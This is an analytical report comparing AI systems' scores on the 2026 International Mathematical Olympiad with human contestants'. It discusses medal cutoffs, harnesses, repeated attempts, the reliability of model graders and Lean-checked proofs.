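China won the team ranking with 232 of 252 points. Its six contestants lost no points on Problems 1, 4 and 5:

| Contestant | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leyan Deng | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Che Liu | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Bolun Zhang | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Zhenqian Peng | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 38 |
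| Yuxuan Peng | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| Chen Yang | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 32 |

The team lost 20 points: seven on Problem 2, seven on Problem 3 and six on Problem 6. The three contestants who missed full marks lost points on different problems. Yang solved Problem 6, the sequence problem, but got nothing for the geometry problem, which most gold medallists in the sample solved. Yuxuan Peng solved the geometry and stick problems but scored only one point on Problem 6.

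The British team scored 163 and shows the same pattern more strongly. Of the 89 points it lost, 88 were on Problems 2, 3 and 6. Apart from Chui, its members scored a total of one point on Problem 3 and four on Problem 6. All five were nearly perfect on Problems 1, 4 and 5, which gave them 20 or 21 points each, enough for a bronze medal but not a silver. Kevin Wai also solved Problem 2 and scored one point on Problem 6, which brought his total to 29 and won him gold. Two North Korean contestants on the IMO's page solved the same four problems without that extra point and received silver medals with 28.

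Some contestants missed full marks on a problem by only one or two points. Arina Prokudina of Russia lost one point, on Problem 3, and finished eighth with 41, according to the IMO's page for her team. Ju Hyon Hwang of North Korea scored 6 out of 7 on each of Problems 1, 3 and 4, so his proofs of all three were nearly complete. Two Americans each lost two points on Problem 5, according to the IMO's page for the United States.

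These small losses are relevant to the AI scores because, to get 42, a system must find the right idea for each problem and write six proofs in which the markers find no gap worth a point. Even very strong contestants often fail to write six such proofs.

### Why the gold cutoff fell from 35 to 29

Medals depend on rank, so the gold cutoff is not a fixed standard of difficulty. It can also move when the Jury awards more or fewer medals. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) counts 72 golds in 2025 (11.4% of contestants) and 55 in 2026 (8.3%).

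The cutoff fell by six points even though a smaller share of contestants won gold, which should have raised it. If the Jury had awarded gold to the same share of contestants as in 2025, the cutoff would have dropped further, to about 28.

The number of contestants who reached 35 points is a more direct comparison. In 2025, 72 contestants did so. In 2026, a contestant with 34 points finished 20th, so only 19 had 35 or more. Extra contestants cannot reduce the number who reach a given score, so the record number of contestants in 2026 does not explain the drop. The strength of the top contestants varies from year to year, but hardly enough to account for such a large difference, so 35 points must have been much harder to reach on the 2026 paper.

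Not every part of the paper was necessarily harder. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, uses Chen's difficulty ratings to describe the 2025 paper. Chen rated five problems between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 at 50. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had five easy or medium problems and one extremely hard one. A strong contestant could solve the first five, get stuck on the last and finish with 35 points.

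In 2026 the difficulty was spread over three problems. A strong contestant could solve Problems 1, 4 and 5 and one of the three harder ones, and finish with about 28 points. But the 2026 paper may have been slightly easier for the top contestants, since seven got full marks, compared with five in 2025. These numbers are small, but they fit Epoch AI's description of the 2025 paper as having one extremely hard problem.

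The gold medal cutoff is therefore a poor measure of AI systems' progress. A system that solved exactly five problems, for a score of 35, would have tied with the lowest-scoring gold medallists in 2025 but finished in the top 20 in 2026.

### Time, tools and attempts

Contestants and AI systems worked on the same problems under different conditions, and the companies have disclosed only some of theirs:

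| | Contestant | Celia | dots-note-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | A set limit, length undisclosed | A set limit, length undisclosed |
| Tools | Writing and drawing instruments | Reportedly algebra and drawing software | Python |
| Attempts | Own rough work, then one script per problem | Undisclosed | Several drafts per problem, number undisclosed |
| Computing | None | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

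Even if the systems had the same 4.5 hours per day as the contestants, a system that can run many copies of a model at once can do more work in that time. A contestant has an average of 90 minutes per problem, including writing the proof by hand, so an idea that fails after an hour uses up much of that time. A harness can try a hundred ideas in parallel and lose almost no time when most of them fail.

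NVIDIA's 4,800 hours of chip time, more than 500 for each hour that a contestant spent in the exam, give a sense of the possible scale. Nobody knows whether Huawei and RedNote used more or less. An hour on a chip is also not equivalent to an hour of human thought, so time is a poor way to compare effort.

Among the three hard problems, software could help most directly with Problem 3, the only one that asks for an answer as well as a proof. A program can search for Liu's best marks when $n$ is small, which can suggest the formula but not prove it. NVIDIA's entry solved four problems without any tools, so tools were not essential for a gold-level score.

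### What extra attempts can add

Extra attempts may have been a larger advantage than code. According to Epoch AI, MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had each model write 32 solutions to each problem on the 2025 paper and then judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Only the winner counted as the model's answer. This took between ten and a hundred times as much computing as a single attempt. The testers said informally that it raised the scores significantly.

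The contestants' results can be used to roughly test Scientific American's comparison with students who hand in only their group's strongest answers. For each team, the table below compares the highest individual total with the sum of the team's best scores on each problem. It leaves out contestants who scored the maximum of 42, because their teams could not improve on that total.

| Group | Best individual total | Total with the best script for each problem |
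|---|---|---|
| China, other three members | 38 | 42 |
| United States, other four members | 39 | 39 |
| Russia, all six members | 41 | 41 |
| North Korea, all six members | 34 | 36 |
| Switzerland, all six members | 29 | 36 |
| United Kingdom, other five members | 29 | 30 |
| South Africa, all six members | 26 | 27 |

If only the best script on each problem had counted, the three Chinese contestants who missed full marks would have scored 42 together, because at least one of them solved each problem. Switzerland's two gold medallists would have gained seven points, because one solved Problem 2 and the other solved Problem 3. The four Americans would have gained nothing, because none scored more than 4 on Problem 3. South Africa's best score on both Problem 3 and Problem 6 was 1, according to the IMO's page for the country, so choosing among its six scripts would hardly help there either.

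Selection can therefore turn a very good set of attempts into a perfect score, but it cannot supply an idea that is missing from all of them. The comparison with AI systems is only an analogy, and selection is less effective for them for two reasons. An AI system has to choose its proof before anyone marks it, whereas the best scripts in the table were chosen using the official marks. Drafts from one model may also all miss the same idea, whereas the members of a team think differently from one another. An AI system can compensate by writing far more than six drafts and revising them.

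### Whether the scores are comparable

Official marking makes the scores comparable in one important respect, because a 7 on Problem 3 means that the markers accepted a complete proof, whether from a contestant or a system. They gave no credit for the number of drafts behind a proof, and a hidden error in a convincing draft would have lost points for either.

The systems also had to decide what to submit without knowing the marks. Epoch AI made this point about the 2025 entries from Google and OpenAI, which got one submission per problem and solved five problems without a logical gap. It considered this reliability the real accomplishment, because nobody can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language. The argument applies at least as well to a score of 42. Contestants also try several approaches on rough paper and hand in only the one that works, so discarding drafts is not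 in itself unfair.

The argument against comparing contestants with the systems is that markers see only the final text. Every contestant has nine hours and no help, so we can infer from a 42 that Deng or Chui is exceptionally good at finding and writing proofs alone. The conditions behind Celia's 42 are mostly unknown, so that score shows only that Huawei's model, harness and computers together produced six correct proofs before the deadline. It doesn't show how often the model finds such a proof.

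Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. The official marks are reliable evidence of whether AI can now produce correct solutions to a full IMO paper. The mark for Problem 3 is especially strong evidence because so few contestants solved it. Judging whether Celia is as good a mathematician as the seven contestants with full marks would require information that Huawei has not published.

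The most useful figure would be the share of each system's first drafts that were correct, since the markers would have given a correct proof 7 points however many drafts it took. If most of dots-note-3.0's drafts for Problem 3 contained a valid proof, the model itself would be close to the best contestants on that problem. If only one draft in a thousand did, much of the credit would belong to the search and the verifier that found it.

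## Where other AI systems gained and lost points

Companies and researchers have tested at least a dozen other models on the 2026 problems. Several published details that Huawei and RedNote have not, such as the score on each problem, the number of attempts and the cost. The totals range from 16 to 42 points, but the markers were very different. IMO coordinators marked one system's proofs, while other experts, language models or a proof-checking program judged the rest.

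### NVIDIA's officially marked entry

Apart from Celia and dots-note-3.0, NVIDIA's system is the only entry known to have official marks. It used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. One was the released model, and NVIDIA had trained the other two further on proofs. Moshkov and colleagues give the points and the computing for each problem:

| Problem | Official points | Search round of the submitted proof | Tokens up to that proof | Chip-hours up to that proof | Chip-hours in total |
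|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.6 million | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36 million | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 613 | 1,246 |

The system produced its four correct proofs within 76 minutes of the start of a session and its two flawed ones within 100 minutes. It then used almost 1,800 more chip-hours on Problems 3 and 6 without finding a proof that it ranked higher. More time within the 4.5-hour limit would probably not have helped.

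The search ran until the deadline on Problems 3 and 6, so no proof of either can have passed all 16 model judgments that the system required. The verifiers gave too much partial credit. Their estimate of about 32 points in total leaves about four for these two problems, but the official markers gave two. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 was too generous by nearly the same amount, so Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot.

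The verifiers made a worse mistake on NVIDIA's 30 practice problems. They accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks, one 6 points and one 0. The proof that got 0 relied on a symmetry that did not exist, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had judged this proof eight times, and all 24 judgments gave it full marks.

A less strict rule would have let through many more wrong proofs. In a test on 300 practice proofs, the verifiers accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs under the strict rule, but 17% when only 14 of the 16 judgments had to be perfect.

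Writing more drafts with the same model also has limited value. On the practice problems, doubling the number of first drafts from one version of Nemotron, from 128 to 256, raised the score from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 drafts from a second version to the original 128 instead raised the score to 159 at about the same cost, because the second version solved problems that the first could not.

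### A better proof of Problem 6 after the deadline

NVIDIA let the search on the two unsolved problems continue. After 8 hours and 25 minutes, in the eighth and last round, the system found a new solution to Problem 6. This took 610 million tokens and 890 chip-hours beyond the contest run. Independent mathematicians gave the solution 4 of 7 points, which would have raised the total to 33. The result on Problem 3 did not improve.

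The mathematicians did not have the official marking scheme, and coordinators might well have given fewer points. In the sample of 42 contestants, incomplete proofs of Problem 6 earned at most 2 points, which suggests that the marking scheme gives them very little credit.

### Claude Opus 5 with single attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published eight days after the second paper, describes a much simpler test. Anthropic gave the model each problem four times, without tools or a harness, and asked for a rigorous proof. Each attempt could use up to 256,000 tokens. One attempt reached this limit, and Anthropic repeated it with a setting that shortens the model's reasoning.

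To mark the 24 proofs, Anthropic had a model write a marking scheme for each problem and checked the schemes against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then marked every proof separately. A proof passed only if all three judged it correct, and all 24 did. Human experts also marked one proof per problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance by its position in the packet. They gave all six proofs 7 points each, for a total of 42.

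This comes close to the figure missing for Celia and dots-note-3.0, the share of first drafts that are correct. For Opus 5 it was four out of four on every problem, including Problem 3. Four attempts are still a small sample. A model that solved Problem 3 only 47% of the time would succeed four times in a row with probability

$$0.47^4 \approx 0.05,$$

so the result suggests that Opus 5 usually solves the problem but does not show that it always does.

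The test also shows that a strong model may need little computing. Six attempts at the token limit add up to about 1.5 million tokens, while NVIDIA's system used 707 million to find its six submissions, including the tokens for checking drafts.

The main weakness is that the human experts saw only six of the proofs. Models alone judged the other 18, and Anthropic made two of those models. Anthropic also organised the expert marking and does not name the experts. But the experts agreed with the models on all six, and the model that wrote the proofs cannot have memorised the solutions, because its training data ends in May 2026, two months before the contest.

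### Five models in different harnesses

*AutoFyn Technical Report* describes a test of how much the harness matters. AutoFyn, a harness from SignalPilot Labs, works in rounds. The model starts each round with an empty conversation and reads only the notes and results saved from earlier rounds. AutoFyn tests a draft by searching small cases for counterexamples and checking the algebra with software.

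The researchers ran five models in AutoFyn, in the coding agent of each model's provider, and in the provider's web interface. They gave 7 points only for a complete argument, and 0 if the proof left out any essential step. A leading model other than the one that had written the proof audited each result, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The totals for two of the three harnesses are:

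| Model | Provider's coding agent | AutoFyn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | +6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | +6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | +11.3 |

The numbers for the last three models are averages of three runs. None of these models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs.

Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, and Opus 4.8 averaged 34.7 over three runs in AutoFyn. If it received no partial credit for Problem 3, it lost only one point in total on the other five problems, so it must have solved Problem 6 completely or almost completely in every run. On the same assumption, GLM 5.2 lost nine points over 15 attempts at those five problems, so at most one of those attempts scored 0.

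AutoFyn may have failed to solve Problem 3 partly because of how it checked claims. A tempting strategy for the second player, which considers only the two longest pieces, works for up to three marks but fails at four. A search through cases with fewer than four marks would find no counterexample, so the model could keep trying to prove a false claim.

The results do not show which part of AutoFyn raised the scores. The harnesses differed in running time, tools, information retrieval and use of several agents, and the researchers did not test these features separately.

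### Cline's test and the 12-cent gold medal

Cline compared eight models in its own coding harness. It gave each model the problem and told it to submit its best complete solution. The models' only tool was for submitting solutions. The instructions prohibited internet access, and Cline found no browsing in the run records.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The markers had a marking scheme and reference solutions, some in Lean.

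| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
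| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

Cline's headline result is that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, won gold for 12 cents. This needs two qualifications.

Cline ran several attempts with every model and took the best mark on each problem, so a total can combine proofs from different attempts. Contestants cannot choose among their scripts after the coordinators have marked them. The prices cover only each model's best run.

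The total also depends heavily on partial credit. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It earned 21 for complete solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5, which alone would have been a bronze medal score, and nine for incomplete proofs of Problems 2, 3 and 6. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro reached 30 in the same way.

The price is remarkable even so. For 12 cents, the model wrote three complete proofs, more than the typical contestant managed.

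### How reliable model markers are

Models seem least reliable as markers when they give partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026), researchers from Huawei and two Hong Kong universities tested 20 models as markers. They planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

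The study measures agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 if two markers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

| Markers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.76 |
| Model and experts, with a reference solution and marking scheme | below 0.70 |
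| Model and experts, with neither | at most 0.53 |

The models also tended to grade too generously. Even with a marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.4 points too many per proof, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 points too few.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model argue for each possible score from 0 to 7 and then compare these arguments over several rounds. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63, still below the experts' agreement with each other.

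If Cline's markers also gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on each of the three incomplete proofs, a gold-medal total of 30 would fall to roughly 24 to 26, which is a silver medal. Cline used newer models as markers, and they may be more accurate. But they gave 3 or 4 points to three proofs of Problem 6, and none of the 42 contestants in the sample got either score on that problem.

The study provides less evidence about how well models grade complete proofs, because its test uses proofs with planted errors. The best evidence for complete proofs is Anthropic's comparison, in which experts confirmed all six of the full marks they checked. The official markers also gave 7 points to each of the four proofs that NVIDIA's verifiers had accepted. A model's verdict that a proof is complete is therefore more trustworthy than a score of 3 or 4, especially if several models agree and have a reference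 solution. The proof with the false symmetry shows that such a verdict can still be wrong.

The two experts in the study gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. So the difference between Fable 5's 41 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 in Cline's test is too small to mean much.

### Proofs that a computer checked

Lean is a language for computer-checked proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. A proof therefore can't be marked generously, but someone still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean matches the contest problem.

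A pipeline called HOA, described in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), gave several models this task. One session of a model writes the proof, and a second session, which cannot see the first one's reasoning, reviews it. The first session can also look up lemmas from earlier accepted proofs. At the end, a program called Comparator checks that the submission proves the original theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. A problem counts as either solved or unsolved.

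| Model | Solved in the Codex coding agent | Solved with HOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues took the formal versions of the six problems from a release on AxiomProver and the 2026 IMO by Axiom, an American AI mathematics company. They did not compare HOA's IMO results with those of AxiomProver, which is Axiom's own system. AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, eight of them within the exam time.

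Using another company's translations prevents the system under test from replacing a problem with an easier one. The translations could still be wrong. The six accepted proofs show that none of them made a problem false, since a false statement cannot be proved. But a translation could be easier than the original, for example because it contains an extra assumption, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Comparator cannot detect this.

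Problems 3, 4 and 5 ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a theorem in Lean normally has to state the answer. If Axiom's versions already contained the answers, the models had less to do than the contestants, especially on Problem 3, where the formula $2^n/(2^{n+1}-1)$ is a strong clue to the best marks.

*Magenta* describes a system that avoids this by writing its own formal statements. K2-Horizon-7B first solves the problem in ordinary language and settles on an answer. A second model translates the problem and that answer into Lean, a third checks the translation against the original, and a fourth writes the formal proof. If Lean rejects the proof, the third model determines whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. A mathematical error goes back to K2-Horizon-7B.

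The system solved all six problems, with an average of 5.7 mathematical corrections per problem. Without feedback from Lean, it solved only one, even with eight to 16 fresh attempts at each problem. In the standard setup, K2-Horizon-7B relies on DeepSeek V4 Flash to check translations, a model with 284 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as its own.

A system that writes its own statements may prove the wrong theorem. The researchers measured how often this happens on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose 30 problems have numerical answers. Without the check on translations, the system produced 11 accepted proofs, five of which had a wrong answer. With the check, it produced 19, all with the right answer.

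That is a large improvement, but with 19 successes the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. A right answer also does not guarantee a faithful translation. For the IMO problems, the researchers had K2-Horizon-375B compare the prose with the formal proof as a final step, but the model could also misjudge whether they match.

### Why the same model received different scores

Several models took part in more than one test, and their results vary:

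| Model | Cline | Provider's coding agent | AutoFyn | Lean, without and with HOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 6 and 6 problems |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 42.0 | 42.0 | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | not tested | not tested | 4 and 6 problems |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | not tested | not tested | 4 and 4 problems |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 20.7 | 32.0 | not tested |

Kimi K3's unofficial scores differ more than those of any other system. The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for it in his informal test, the same score he reported for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Cline reported 35, with three points lost on Problem 2 and four on Problem 6.

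Generous marking by Das could explain this, but the HOA results suggest another cause. Kimi K3 proved four of the formal problems on its own and all six when a second session reviewed its work. So the model can solve the whole paper, but not reliably, and its score depends on whether the harness detects a failed attempt and lets the model try again. Cline warns that small changes to the prompt, repeated attempts and the service that runs the model can all shift the results. Cline also had to fix faults in its harness after the first round of tests.

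GLM 5.2's scores support the same explanation. For a model of this strength, the choice of harness mattered more than the marker. GLM 5.2 scored almost the same in two ordinary coding harnesses, even though the two tests used different markers and standards. It scored about 11 points higher in AutoFyn.

The strongest models depend much less on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scored at least 40 in every test, and Opus 5 used no harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro also gained nothing from HOA on the IMO problems, presumably because it could not find the approaches needed for the two remaining problems.

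### Which problems separated the systems

Problems 2, 3 and 6 separated the AI systems, as they did the contestants. The clearest comparison uses Cline's test, which also lists the median score of all contestants on each problem:

| Problem | Median contestant | Models with 7 points, out of 8 | NVIDIA's official points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
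| 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Problem 5 is the exception. The median contestant scored only 2 points on these functional inequalities, but every model except Qwen 3.6, the weakest in the test, solved it completely. Even GLM 5.2, which scored 0 on Problems 2, 3 and 6, got all 7 points. Problems of this type are common in olympiads, so the models have probably learned the standard substitutions from many worked examples.

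Systems that could revise their work had less trouble with Problem 2. NVIDIA's system solved it in the second round, and the total scores in AutoFyn are too high for there to have been many failures on it. In Cline's simpler harness, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 produced a complete proof.

Most of the evidence suggests that Problem 3 was harder for AI than Problem 6. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 failed to solve Problem 3 in any of their runs, while Opus 4.8 apparently solved Problem 6 almost every time in AutoFyn. More computing brought NVIDIA's system closer to a proof of Problem 6 but not of Problem 3. However, Kimi K3 scored 7 on Problem 3 and only 3 on Problem 6 in Cline's test. The two problems were also close in difficulty for the contestants in the sample.

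No problem clearly separated the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 5 have each scored 42 in at least one test with some human review. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 lost one or two points in other tests, but expert markers can disagree by that much.
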